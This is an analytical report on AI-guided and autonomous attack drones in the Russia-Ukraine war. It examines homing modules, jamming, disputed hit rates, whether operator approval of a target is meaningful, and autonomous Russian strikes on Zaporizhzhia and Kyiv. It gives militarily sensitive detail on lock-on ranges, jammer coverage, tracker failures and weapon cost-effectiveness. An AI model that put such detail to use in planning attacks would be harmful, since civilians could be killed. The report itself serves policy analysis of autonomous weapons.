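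A New York Times reporter watched a test by NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company that makes a homing module. The test pilot locked the drone onto a moving car from less than a mile away and took his hands off the controls. The driver tried for half an hour to shake off the drone and failed. The conditions were easy, with daylight, low speeds, no branches or power lines in the way, and no other vehicles that the tracker could mistake for the target. The pilot also took back control just before each impact, which he could do only because his link still worked.

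Lock-on distance depends heavily on the camera. If a camera has 640 pixels across a 90-degree view, a 6-metre truck seen from the side is about 4 pixels wide at 500 metres. A camera with 1,280 pixels across 60 degrees makes the truck 13 pixels wide at that distance, but only 3 at 2,000 metres. NORDA's early modules locked on from 400 metres, and by the summer of 2025 its fifth software version locked on from 2,000 metres.

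CSIS reports that Russia's portable jammers protect valuable equipment within 200 to 300 metres, so a drone that has locked on from 500 metres can fly through the jamming. Stronger jammers can cut the link before the drone locks on. In the earlier example of a 10-watt jammer beside a truck, the protected link failed 530 metres away and the unprotected one 7.6 kilometres away. On the drone with the protected link, a tracker that locks on at 500 metres is 30 metres too late, while one that works at 2,000 metres can lock on well before the link fails. Neither tracker helps the drone with the unprotected link, because homing replaces the link only after the pilot has chosen a target, and the pilot cannot make out a truck from 7.6 kilometres.

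The VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian module, can help a drone cross a jammed area earlier in the flight. The pilot switches on a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until the link returns. This works if the jamming ends before the drone reaches the target.

### How homing fails

A Ukrainian drone commander called Michael tested a homing system "a couple of times" and found the results inconclusive, according to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025). The drone could lock on only if the target stood out clearly from its background, which summer vegetation made less likely. The software also had trouble following soldiers in woodland, and most small attack drones carried low-resolution cameras.

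Trackers lose objects that pass behind something. Suppose a truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour disappears behind trees for two seconds. A similar truck following 28 metres behind will by then have reached the point where the first one vanished. The tracker may pick up the second truck, and the drone then attacks a vehicle that nobody marked. This hardly matters in a military convoy, but on an ordinary road the following vehicle could be a civilian one, such as a bus.

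Smoke and darkness both hide targets from ordinary cameras. The Bumblebees of 2025 had no night cameras and flew only by day. The Hornet is a larger winged drone from the same company. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026), which draws on Russian examinations of wreckage, relays Russian reports of an experimental thermal camera on the Hornet in early spring 2026. It also mentions Hornets that missed because the automatic dive did not allow for small obstacles.

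Decoys cause a different kind of mistake, which the pilot would make even with a perfect link. If a pilot marks an inflatable tank, the drone will steer into it as accurately as into a real one.

Photographs in The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* show trucks that Russian crews have painted with white zebra stripes and leaf patterns, apparently to confuse Ukrainian software. The paint may stop software from recognising a truck and pointing it out to the operator. But if the operator spots and marks the truck anyway, bold stripes could make it easier to track, judging by Michael's remark about backgrounds.

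### What Ukraine has fielded

The Fourth Law, a company in Kyiv, sells a guidance module called the TFL-1. It cost $50 to $100 in early 2025, according to CSIS, and about $70 that October, according to DroneXL (2026). RBC-Ukraine (2025), citing *Le Monde*, reports that the module steers the drone over the last 400 to 500 metres. The total number delivered is not public, but UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* says about 20 brigades use it. The drone maker Vyriy started mass-producing a model with the module built in, as Hubina (2025) reported in *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones*. A complete night-vision drone with the TFL-1 costs 48,000 hryvnias, roughly $1,100, and razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone* says the guidance adds 10 per cent to the cost.

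Auterion, an American and German software company, supplies a more expensive kit. A $50 million Pentagon contract in 2025 covered 33,000 kits, according to Euromaidan Press' *FT*, or about $1,500 each. In July 2026 Auterion (2026) announced the delivery of 50,000 more, fitted to Shrike drones from the Ukrainian maker Skyfall. The German government is paying, according to a defence source cited in *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026). In The Decoder's *Auterion presents autonomous drone chip Skynode S for combat use*, Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, compares the kit to "fire and forget" missiles, for which a human sets the target.

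Schmidt's company, now called Perennial Autonomy, has also traded as Swift Beat. A source close to the company said in April 2026 that Ukraine had received tens of thousands of Bumblebees (Rozouvan, 2026, *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine*). A defence source said Ukraine also used more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to September, mostly with AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). The company does not publish the Hornet's specifications. Shumlianskyi gives its average lock-on distance as 300 to 500 metres, based on the Russian wreckage reports, and cites an estimate by an analyst at the German newspaper *Bild* that it costs less than €5,000.

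These drones spread quickly. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that the AI revolution on the battlefield had not yet arrived. A year later, Axe wrote in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) that homing had reached small attack drones on a large scale in 2025 and mid-range ones in 2026.

Drones that home on a target a human has chosen still seem to be a minority of Ukraine's drones. NORDA counted more than 50,000 modules delivered by the end of 2025, and another Ukrainian company, X-Drone, more than 30,000 drones with its software. Adding Auterion's first 33,000 kits gives about 113,000, whereas Ukraine budgeted for 9 million drones in 2026. The New York Times reported in December 2025 that drones under full human control were far more abundant, which fits the delivery figures better than DroneXL's description of homing as standard across Ukraine's small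 attack drones by October 2025.

### Hit rates with and without homing

Most of the published hit rates come from companies that sell homing systems. One check on these figures is the ordinary success rate of small attack drones, which Small Wars Journal (2026) puts at 20 to 50 per cent from fragmentary Ukrainian reports. Another is the record of the HX-2, an AI-equipped drone made by the German company Helsing. Militarnyi's *WELT* describes a Ukrainian document showing poor front-line results, and razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania* gives much better results from a military exercise.

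| Source of the figure | Without homing | With homing | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators and makers interviewed by CSIS | 10–15%; skilled pilots 30–50% | 70–80% | Mixed, since some sell the systems |
| Ukrainian sources in Small Wars Journal | 20–50% | None given | No product to sell, as far as is known |
| Auterion's chief executive, in The Decoder | 20–40% | 100% in first uses | Sells the system |
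| The Fourth Law's founder, in Hubina | None given | Two to four times as effective | Sells the system |
| First TFL-1 trial, in RBC-Ukraine | None given | 10 of 10 | Soldiers took part; the seller benefits |
| Bumblebee sales pamphlet, in The New York Times | None given | Over 70% | Sells the system |
| HX-2 at the front, in Militarnyi | None given | 5 of 14 (36%) | The customer's document |
| HX-2 in Lithuania, in razomua.media | None given | 15 of 17 (88%) | An army exercise, with nobody defending in earnest |

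None of these is a trial in which the same crews attacked similar targets with and without homing. The figures may also count different things. If 60 of 100 drones get close enough to lock on and 70 per cent of those hit, a maker can advertise a 70 per cent hit rate while the crew sees 42 hits from 100 launches.

Small trials are also weak evidence of a weapon's true hit rate. A module that hits three times out of four would score ten out of ten in about one trial in 18. The HX-2's 14 attempts, five of which hit, are also too few to establish its true rate, and according to the document, unstable video and awkward touchscreen controls contributed to the result, as well as limited target acquisition. Helsing disputes this account and reports a hit rate close to 100 per cent in trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya.

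Michael told *Forbes* that a skilled pilot with good equipment can reach the 80 per cent hit rate that developers advertise. This is consistent with the claim that homing doubles the number of hits, because *Forbes* also reported that jamming brings down at least half of small attack drones before they reach the target. If jamming stops exactly half, a pilot who would otherwise hit 80 per cent of the time hits 40 per cent of the time. A tracker that steers no better than the pilot but keeps working after the link fails could bring the rate back up to 80 per cent, though it would add nothing without jamming.

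A doubling therefore seems plausible where jammers protect the target closely. Only crews with a low hit rate can improve fourfold, since a pilot who already hits half the time can at most double that rate. Resilience Media reports that about nine in ten manually flown drones fail in areas of intense jamming. Homing cannot help those that lose contact before the pilot has seen a target.

The exact hit rate hardly matters to a buyer of the cheapest guidance modules. If guidance adds 10 per cent to the price of a drone, it pays for itself once the hit rate rises from 20 to 22 per cent. If the rate rises to 40 per cent, the cost of each hit falls by almost half.

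### Does approving a target count as choosing it?

In the NORDA test, a person found the car and marked it, but newer drones help find targets. The New York Times reports that a Bumblebee's software draws green squares around soldiers, vehicles and bunkers, often before the pilot has noticed them, and that a person must then choose one as the target. The source close to the company told Rozouvan that the drone was "intentionally built to not be fully autonomous".

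Ukraine's Khartia Brigade, in which Lipa serves, has described the Bumblebee as able to work with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *«Спинити розвиток уже неможливо»* (2026). The two accounts agree if "without a pilot" means the flight after somebody has locked on, but not if the drone also picks the target. The public evidence does not settle whether it does, because the company has a reason to stress human control and a soldier might call any drone that flies itself pilotless.

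Accounts differ more on what the Hornet's operator decides. Shumlianskyi writes that the operator receives prompts about the types of target detected and independently decides which to attack. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s newest drones don’t need Starlink* says the operator only approves targets that the Hornet designates. An officer of the First Azov Corps, which flies Hornets against Russian supply trucks, told The War Zone that the drone can recognise a target and attack it with no operator involved. The officer first said that a person "usually" makes the final decision, then that the unit's policy reserves it exclusively for the operator. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports that the company declined to explain the piloting system.

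If the officer is right, the Hornet can be an autonomous weapon, and a unit's policy keeps a human in the loop. The Bumblebee is designed to require a human in the loop, if its maker's account is accurate.

A person who approves a proposed target selects it in the sense used here, because they decide that this particular object will be attacked. An artillery commander who approves a target found by a scout makes the same decision. But the approval is meaningful only if the drone does not attack without it and the person can see enough to know when to refuse.

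The Hornet's operator may have little time for this. At its cruising speed of 100 to 120 kilometres an hour, the drone covers 300 to 500 metres in 9 to 18 seconds. That may be enough time to recognise a fuel tanker on a known military supply road, but not to find out who is driving it. The operator can send the drone round for another look, but this uses battery power and reduces the chance of surprise.

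Software that proposes a target also changes the operator's task. An operator searching the picture unaided needs a reason to believe that a shape is a military truck, but once the software has labelled it as one, the operator only needs to find no reason to object, which is easier to do carelessly. Rejection rates would be useful evidence of whether operators are checking. They clearly are if they reject one proposal in five, but a rate of one in a thousand would mean either that the software is excellent or that approval has become a habit. No such figures are public for the Hornet.

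### Why homing passes for proof that jamming forces autonomy

The Norwegian headline of Valle (2026), *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, means roughly that jamming is forcing AI drones into existence in Ukraine. According to the sentence below it, people still fly the drones manually, and neural networks recognise objects and steer the last part of the way. Resilience Media calls jamming arguably an even bigger driver of autonomy than the shortage of pilots. Both claims plausibly explain why armies buy homing drones, but readers who take "autonomy" to mean choosing targets will conclude much more than the evidence from these drones supports.

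Homing shows that the denial premise is often true for the last few hundred metres and that the alternatives premise is false as it stands. However, homing cannot reach targets that nobody had found when the link failed. A programmed route can also be enough to reach a chosen target without a link. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones in trucks to Russian air bases, and after losing their signal the drones continued on programmed routes and hit their assigned targets, according to 24 Канал.

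Euromaidan Press overstates what homing can do when it says that a $1.5 million Starlink jammer has nothing left to disrupt. Such a jammer covers a radius of about 2.5 kilometres, five times the Hornet's longest usual lock-on distance. If the jammer is next to the target, a Hornet that relies on Starlink loses contact with its operator well over a minute before impact, too early for anyone to approve a truck on the road ahead. The drone then needs one of its other radio links, or permission to attack without human approval. The jammer is irrelevant only if the drone attacks without approval, so the article's argument depends on an ability that Azov says it does not use.

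Jamming is only one reason for fitting the software. A drone analyst in Ukraine's 413th regiment told *Business Insider*, according to 24 Канал, that Hornets can lose their Starlink connection just by diving steeply. Mykyta Rozhkov of the Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics added that automatic functions let one operator control more drones. The Azov officer estimated that jamming makes up about 10 per cent of Russia's effort against drones, after nets, interceptors and hundreds of soldiers with shotguns. These other defences would threaten a drone just as much if it chose its own target.

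### Is homing a short step from target selection?

Critics and advocates of autonomous weapons often agree that a drone that homes on a chosen target is a short step from one that chooses its own. A drone that recognises trucks, draws a square around one and steers into whatever its operator selects already has the camera and processor it needs to attack without an operator's selection. CSIS describes a Ukrainian kit, ZIR, that automatically detects and locks onto tanks, infantry and trucks from a kilometre away. Its software also recognises civilian cars and minivans. The Fourth Law presents homing as the first stage of a five-stage plan for full autonomy, with automatic targeting as the third. Auterion promises that a software update will let its Shrike drones swarm, with no new hardware.

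X-Drone has gone further. It first trained software to hit objects such as oil tanks, and its founder told The New York Times that its quadcopters can now attack Russian soldiers with or without a human in the loop. He said a pilot can abort an attack the software has chosen, but the drones could hunt without a pilot if communications failed. The newspaper could not establish whether any had done so. In June 2026 Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said the next step was cheap drones that search for and destroy targets, according to dev.ua's *Fedorov* (2026). Small Wars Journal has since discussed a report that ten Ukrainian drones searched for and destroyed targets in a test.

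DroneXL objects that the difference between homing and autonomous search is more than an engineering detail. It notes that Ukraine deliberately has people choose distant targets because the drones sent to strike them spend hours over civilian areas. RBC-Ukraine's *Штучний інтелект та "автопілот"* (2026) also identifies the danger of hitting civilians as the obstacle to full autonomy.

A tracking drone has to follow one object that a person has already judged, while a searching drone has to judge everything it passes. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 vehicles on a road are military, and the software classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly. It will flag about 48 military vehicles and about 48 civilian ones, so half of its attacks would be on civilians. On a road that only the army uses, the same software would make almost no such mistakes. Moving from tracking to searching is therefore a small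 step for a force that operates in empty country or accepts many errors, but a large one for a force that must tell a delivery van from an army van.

A Khartia captain who integrates new technology told The New York Times in 2025 that AI weapons were brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control. He said that if full autonomy were the top of the Empire State Building, Ukraine was "only on the first floor". His standard for full autonomy was a weapon that could rank and pursue many kinds of target over a long flight, which is much harder than finding a truck on a road.

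The step from homing on a chosen target to selecting one is short, which matters a great deal for any treaty. An inspector who took apart a Hornet would find the same parts whether or not its crew had to approve each target, and a unit could change its policy overnight. But the shortness of the step is only weak evidence that jamming makes it necessary. If an update is enough to add target selection, an army also gives up less by going without it today, because it can add it later. The Azov corps says it already has drones that can attack without an operator. It flies them against an enemy that jams them, but still tells its operators to decide whether to attack.

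## Drones that choose their own targets

The best evidence for the argument would be a weapon that selected a target in combat without a communications link and hit something no other weapon could have reached. For years the evidence was thin. A UN panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones used in Libya in 2020 could attack without a data connection, but it did not make clear whether any had chosen a target or killed anyone. Two cases involving Russian drones in 2026 are better documented. In July, a drone with no control antenna killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, and in December, jet-powered drones hit Kyiv even though Ukraine was jamming satellite navigation and the pilots' radio links.

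### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, about six Molniyas, Russia's cheap winged attack drones, approached the city of Zaporizhzhia. Their operators had sent at least one to a particular petrol station. It failed to fly around a nearby building and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) adds that the drone hit a wall and that its wreckage killed them.

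The New York Times reported seven weeks later that software had guided the attack. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the account, which relies on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators who examined the wreckage of this drone and of other Molniyas that had struck the city. Inside they found the Jetson Orin, a computer costing a few hundred dollars that the American company Nvidia makes for robots and machine vision. Its contents were not encrypted, so the experts could read the stored pictures and code.

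They believe that an attack works like this:

1. Before launch, a person programs the drone to fly to a place, such as a petrol station, and loads images of the terrain on the way.
2. In flight, the computer compares the camera's view with these images to keep the drone on course.
3. Near the destination, recognition software looks for the kinds of object that its developers trained it to find, such as propane tanks.
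4. The software picks one of these objects, and the drone steers into it.

The evidence is stronger for the first two steps than for the last two.

| Evidence | What investigators infer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras but no control antennas | Nobody steered the drones after launch | Whether software or a stored position decided where they dived |
| No radio signals from the group | Nobody was watching their video | As above |
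| Terrain images in the computer | The drones could navigate without satellites | Nothing about target selection follows from this |
| Code listing types of object | The drones could recognise targets and attack them | Whether this code had picked anything before the crash |
| A Jetson Orin in each of two wrecks shown to reporters | The drones had enough computing power to choose targets | The same computer can also run navigation or terminal homing |

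Some of the Molniyas had failed to explode and were nearly intact. The reporters photographed the computers in two of them, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that both were Jetson Orins. This is good independent evidence about the hardware. The article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, though that drone probably carried the same equipment. The interpretation of the code comes from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in publicising both Russian autonomous weapons and the Western parts inside them.

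A bigger gap in the evidence is that the drone crashed before it reached the tanks. The software may have chosen a tank and steered towards it without allowing for the building in between, or the drone may have hit the building while still following its programmed course, which could have happened without any recognition software.

Much of the coverage went further. The title of Katola (2026), *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, presents the choice as fact. Дзеркало тижня's *Повністю автономний дрон-вбивця випробувано в Україні* says that the computer, not a human, decided to strike the petrol station, although Meduza and The Insider report that people had sent the drone there. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS was more careful, calling the attack the first documented instance of a Russian drone with an autonomous system causing civilian deaths, which is true whether or not the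 system had picked a tank.

### Choosing the station and choosing the tank

If the investigators are right, a person chose the petrol station and software was to choose an object inside it. The software therefore selects the target under this report's definition. It is less clear whether it does so under the US directive, because the tanks at one station might count as a specific group that the operator had selected. That would depend on what the drone does if it strays. The operator's choice limits it tightly if it can attack only at the programmed station, but if it attacks the first propane tank it sees anywhere, it could hit one behind a restaurant three streets away.

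Petrol stations do not move, so this attack did not need software that selects targets. The drone could have carried the station's coordinates and used its terrain images to get there. That might not have been accurate enough to hit a tank at the station. If half of the drones land within 20 metres of their aim point, with errors spread evenly in all directions, fewer than 2 per cent will land within 3 metres of it. A drone can correct the last few metres by using its camera to find the tank. But a person could also mark the tank on an aerial photograph before launch and have the drone match its camera's view to that photograph. This would be terminal homing on a target that a human chose.

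Molniyas of this kind would be better evidence for the alternatives premise if they hit targets that nobody could have located in advance. For example, Beskrestnov said at a press briefing, reported in UNITED24 Media's *Russia Is Reshaping Air Warfare With AI Drones That Hunt Without GPS*, that a person can instruct a drone to find a railway line, follow it until it meets a train, and attack the locomotive. The crew doesn't need to know where the train is or whether there is one. A documented strike of this sort, by a drone without a link, would be much stronger evidence than Zaporizhzhia. But Beskrestnov described only what a drone can do, and Russia has already hit trains with drones that pilots steered over Starlink or mesh radio.

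### Earlier tests, and Ukraine's own

Ukraine says Russia had been testing autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia since May. By 1 July, according to Lenta.ru's *Российская «Молния» атаковала цель без пилота* (2026), Beskrestnov had reported a Molniya attacking a Ukrainian site without a pilot. He had already found wreckage with a camera and a small computer but no antenna. Three days before the fatal strike, Zakharchenko's *Kremlin Employing AI-Controlled Attack, Recce Drones Over Zaporizhzhia* (2026) described mass deployment in the region. That is hard to reconcile with The New York Times' description of the system as experimental. Russia may have been testing on a large scale, but there are no public figures for the number of autonomous Molniyas.

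In September, Beskrestnov said that Russian Molniya drones were using AI to search for targets and hit them on their own, as Lenta.ru's *На Украине рассказали об умных ударах российских «Молний» с ИИ* (2026) reports, citing a Telegram channel.

Ukraine has also been testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, its former defence minister. Meduza noted in August that nobody had reported any deaths from these tests. The tests seem to conflict with the Ukrainian defence ministry's rule that a human must verify the target of an interception, unless the ministry treats tests or attacks on ground targets differently.

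The timing of the Crimean tests also fits the argument poorly. Ukraine still had Starlink at full speed that summer, and Russia's Starlink jammers covered only small areas. Ukrainian forces were therefore testing drones that chose their own targets while pilots could probably still steer drones over much of the peninsula. The tests show that an army can want such weapons while it still has other ways to attack. An army may sensibly prepare for losing a link before it happens, and Ukraine's links did get worse in the autumn.

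### Shaheds over Kyiv

Jamming has a much clearer role in the second case. In a Japanese-language report by Ukrinform, Beskrestnov describes a contest over Kyiv that went through four stages:

1. Ukraine set up jammers that stopped Shaheds from using satellite navigation over the city.
2. Russia began steering the drones by radio. For what Beskrestnov calls a month of hell, they hit bridges, warehouses, petrol stations and businesses.
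3. Ukraine hurriedly built a second system to jam the radio control. The drones did not crash, but lost track of where they were and circled over the city and its suburbs looking for a signal, which gave air-defence crews longer to shoot them down.
4. Russia started using Susanin, an optical navigation system that electronic warfare does not affect.

On 2 December Russia attacked Kyiv and its suburbs in daylight with 29 jet-powered drones. They killed nine people and injured 47, according to NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026), and damaged four blocks of flats, an educational institution, the National Opera, the German embassy and 37 vehicles. Beskrestnov wrote that day that, because of the two jamming systems, Russia was attacking the city "practically 'at random'" with autonomous guidance, as translated in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare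 Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*. The next day a jet drone hit the roof of a shopping centre and killed at least four people, and another killed one person in a block of flats.

Beskrestnov knows the equipment well, but he was also defending Ukraine's jammers. He complained in the same account that people were sending him hate and curses as if the strikes were his fault. If his explanation is right, the jammers worked even on a day when drones reached the centre of Kyiv.

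### Navigation or target selection?

NV says that jamming was "forcing them to select targets using on-board systems", but in the remarks it quotes, Beskrestnov mentions only autonomous guidance. Elsewhere he has mostly described navigation. In 24 Канал's *Не реагує на РЕБ* (2026), he calls Susanin imperfect and inaccurate, and the article describes it as optical navigation still in field trials.

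His phrase "searching for a target" has probably added to the confusion. NV reports him saying that a Shahed that loses remote guidance normally searches for a target until its fuel runs out, but in Ukrinform's version the jammed drones search for a signal. Ukrinform also reports him saying that the first set of jammers stopped drones from using satellite navigation to look for targets. A satellite-navigation receiver can only find a position, so "target" there must mean coordinates stored in the drone.

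Russia used a different program on 2 December, according to NV. Vlasti.net's *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей на базі ШІ* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, says that a drone running this program strikes anywhere. *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen* (Stanovych, 2026) describes the same behaviour in its title. If that is accurate, neither a person nor software selected what these drones hit. They were therefore not autonomous in the sense used here, though they may be just as dangerous to the people underneath.

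Susanin's hardware also suggests that it is used for navigation. The Ukrainian research group Molfar and the technology outlet AIN, in *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), report that Susanin runs on a board like the Raspberry Pi 4, a computer the size of a credit card, and that Russia installs it on Geran-4s, Geran-5s and Molniyas. Comparing a camera picture with stored images takes little computing power. American Tomahawk missiles did it in the 1980s, and the equivalent unit in Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile uses a processor that runs at roughly 25 megahertz. Molfar and AIN treat finding and classifying possible targets as a separate task, and for that they name more capable computers, such as the Jetson Orin.

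At the earlier briefing, however, Beskrestnov included Gerans with Susanin among the weapons that can recognise objects such as warehouses without further control. According to Vlasti.net, the Financial Times also reports that Russia is increasingly sending drones with automatic target detection against Kyiv. Russia may be flying several versions, some of which can recognise targets as well as navigate.

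The pattern of hits could help settle this. Drones that recognise warehouses should mostly hit warehouses and similar-looking buildings. Drones that only navigate, and do so badly, should land near places a person had chosen. Drones that dive at random should show no pattern. Damage to flats, parked cars and an opera house does not look like the work of software trained on warehouses. A small navigation error could explain the strike near the opera house, which is 300 metres from the headquarters of Ukraine's security service, a building that a Russian drone had hit in September. A jet drone flying at 500 kilometres an hour covers that distance in just over two seconds. One hit is weak evidence, however, because central Kyiv has many buildings that Russia might want to destroy, and debris from drones that Ukraine shot down may have caused some of the damage.

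Others doubt that the strikes were random. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, thinks the more frequent attacks on central Kyiv reflect a change in tactics and a greater willingness to take risks. Kyrylo Budanov, who heads the Ukrainian president's office, accused Russia of openly targeting diplomatic missions. If either is right, people in Russia chose the area and may have chosen the buildings.

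On the public evidence, the guidance systems of the drones flown over Kyiv most likely navigate without selecting targets. Finding a list of target types in the wreckage, like the one investigators describe at Zaporizhzhia, would change that conclusion.

### Did jamming cause these designs?

Jamming is only one reason to remove a drone's communications link. A drone that transmits nothing is harder to detect, needs no pilot and saves the price of a good radio. Russia also had another reason, because it had lost access to Starlink in February.

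| Explanation | Prediction | Molniyas at Zaporizhzhia | Shaheds over Kyiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Drones use autonomy where jamming is heavy, and keep a radio for where it is not | Doubtful, since they had no radio link at all | Fits: the change followed new jammers |
| Radio silence | Drones never transmit | Fits | Does not fit the drones that looked for a signal |
| Too few pilots, or mass launches | More drones in the air than pilots could steer | Uncertain: waves of attacks, but a group of only about six | Poor fit |
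| Lower cost | The computer costs less than the link it replaces | Fits if the alternative is a mesh radio | Fits |
| Loss of Starlink | The change comes after February 2026 | Fits the tests, but the research began earlier | Poor fit, because radio control came in between |

Jamming explains the sequence over Kyiv well. Each Russian change followed a Ukrainian one, and the drones seem to have kept their radios, as a designer would want if the link still works for most of the flight. But Russia did not invent Susanin in response to the second jamming system, because Beskrestnov was already describing Gerans with Susanin at the briefing published on 1 November, a day before news of that system appeared. Russia had faced satellite-navigation jamming over Kyiv for years, which is reason enough to develop optical navigation. The second system may then have made Russia rely on Susanin sooner than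 planned.

The missing antennas at Zaporizhzhia are harder to explain by jamming. If the worry is a jammer near the target, it makes sense to keep the radio and let the software take over when the link fails. Without a radio, operators can't redirect the drone or call it off early in the flight. Leaving the radio out makes more sense if the aim is to stay hidden. Many drone detectors work by picking up a drone's transmissions, and Zakharchenko's article warns that the autonomous Molniyas may evade them. Ukraine's Pluton receiver, for instance, would pick up nothing from a drone that never transmits. Russia might also have left out the radios to test what the software could do alone.

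The pilot shortage does not explain much in Kyiv. The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, cited by Kryzhanivska, counts 60 to 65 jet drones sent against the city in daylight over 48 hours. Assuming about eight hours of daylight a day, that is roughly four an hour. If Russia launched them at an even rate, about four pilots could have steered them all, even with each drone taking a pilot's full attention for an hour. A large wave would need more pilots, so the shortage may explain more in bigger attacks.

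Cost is a better explanation than it first looks, but it is partly tied to jamming. Suppose the rest of a drone costs $1,000. Adding a mesh radio at $5,740, the invoice price given earlier, brings the total to $6,740, while adding a $400 computer brings it to $1,400. Molfar and AIN suggest that large numbers could make up for an error rate of 25 per cent. Even if a quarter of the autonomous drones hit the wrong thing and the piloted ones never miss, each correct hit costs about $1,870 with the computer and $6,740 with the radio. But a basic analogue radio costs far less than either the mesh radio or the computer, so the computer saves a lot of money only when the alternative is a link that can survive jamming or reach deep into Ukraine. Jamming may therefore be part of the reason the computer looks cheap.

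Russian researchers started this work long before the Starlink switch-off. Molfar and AIN trace work on navigation without GPS to at least 2022. In 2023 a co-founder of the Russian drone maker Albatross told the defence ministry that he was discussing AI guidance for small attack drones with a software team. Neither the loss of Starlink nor Kyiv's second jamming system can therefore have prompted the research, though earlier jamming could have, since both armies were already jamming each other in 2022.

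Molfar and AIN still give the best reason for linking autonomy to lost communications. Without Starlink or a complicated mesh network, they argue, a force can strike targets far behind the front only if it knows their coordinates beforehand, and software that selects targets would let it attack moving ones as well. This narrower form of the alternatives premise is sound, but it applies only to moving targets, and the petrol station and the buildings in central Kyiv were stationary.

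Some Russian drones respond to jamming in simpler ways. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), a Ukrainian officer with the call sign Secret says that some keep flying when his unit jams them, while others turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. His soldiers switch the jamming on and off so that a drone keeps turning round until it runs out of fuel. This gives Russia a good reason to change what its drones do when they lose their signal, but not necessarily to let software choose targets. After the unit deployed one of its jammers, Russian drones began to fly around the position. Russia also fits other Molniyas with mesh radios or fibre-optic cables to counter jamming.

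### Accuracy and harm to civilians

Nobody has published a hit rate for the autonomous Molniyas or for Shaheds guided by Susanin. Published accounts make clear the fate of only one drone in the group of about six at Zaporizhzhia, and it missed the station. Other AI-equipped Molniyas failed to explode, possibly for reasons unrelated to their software.

The attacks on Kyiv allow a rough comparison between piloted and autonomous drones. Beskrestnov says the Shaheds hit bridges, warehouses, petrol stations and businesses when pilots steered them by radio. When the drones guided themselves on 2 December, the damage included flats, an educational institution and a car park, which suggests that they had become less accurate. That attack killed nine people with 29 drones, or about one person for every three drones launched, but there is no matching figure for the month of piloted attacks. The December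 attacks also came in daylight, when more people are in the streets, and Russia may have been aiming at different places.

Russia may be flying these drones by day because their guidance is still immature. Kryzhanivska notes that the drones are more effective at night, and Luzghin thinks Russia is using the raids to calibrate its optical guidance and studying civilians' videos to see what the drones hit. Cameras can find far more landmarks by day. At night they may have to rely on lit roads, and Beskrestnov has warned that Ukraine might need to turn off those lights, according to *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground* (Stanovych, 2026). If the raids are tests, their accuracy is a poor guide to how accurate the same drones will be in a year.

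Human guidance does not protect civilians if the pilot means to hit them. Pilots reportedly steered the Shaheds that hit a passenger train in January. Moroziuk describes pilots of small drones near the front stalking civilians on their way to work. The UN recorded 372 civilian deaths in government-controlled Ukraine in October 2026, twice as many as in October 2025. That count covers every kind of weapon, but pilots were then steering many of the Shaheds that reached Kyiv.

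A live link makes a drone more likely to hit what its pilot wants to hit. Losing that accuracy is a serious problem for an army trying to spare civilians, but much less of one for an army content to hit almost anything in a city. Russia's readiness to fly these drones over Kyiv is therefore weak evidence about whether they would be useful to a force that has to tell a warehouse from a block of flats.

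## What is lost if weapons without a link may not choose targets

The cost premise is that an army gives up too much military value if it forbids weapons from choosing targets after they lose contact. No army has published the numbers needed to test this, so the model below uses invented ones. The model cannot measure the loss in a real war, but it shows what the loss depends on.

Suppose an army launches 100 drones. Forty keep their link throughout and hit 80 per cent of the time. The other 60 lose it. If the operator marked a target before the link failed, the drone homes on it and hits 70 per cent of the time. If not, the drone can hit something only by choosing a target itself, which works 40 per cent of the time. Pilots and makers have reported hit rates near 80 and 70 per cent, but the 40 per cent is a guess.

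| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Drones that keep their link | 40 | 40 |
| Drones that lose it after marking | 45 | 10 |
| Drones that lose it before marking | 15 | 50 |
| Expected hits with a link only | 32 | 32 |
| Expected hits with homing added | 63.5 | 39 |
| Expected hits with target selection added | 69.5 | 59 |

The general formula is:

expected hits = 0.8K + 0.7M + 0.4U

- K is the number of drones that keep their link.
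- M is the number that lose it after the operator has marked a target.
- U is the number that lose it before then.

A ban on target selection removes only the last term. The army then loses 6 hits in case A, about 9 per cent of its total, and 20 hits in case B, about a third. Jammers cut 60 links in both cases, so the value of target selection depends less on how many links are lost than on how often the link fails before a person has found a target.

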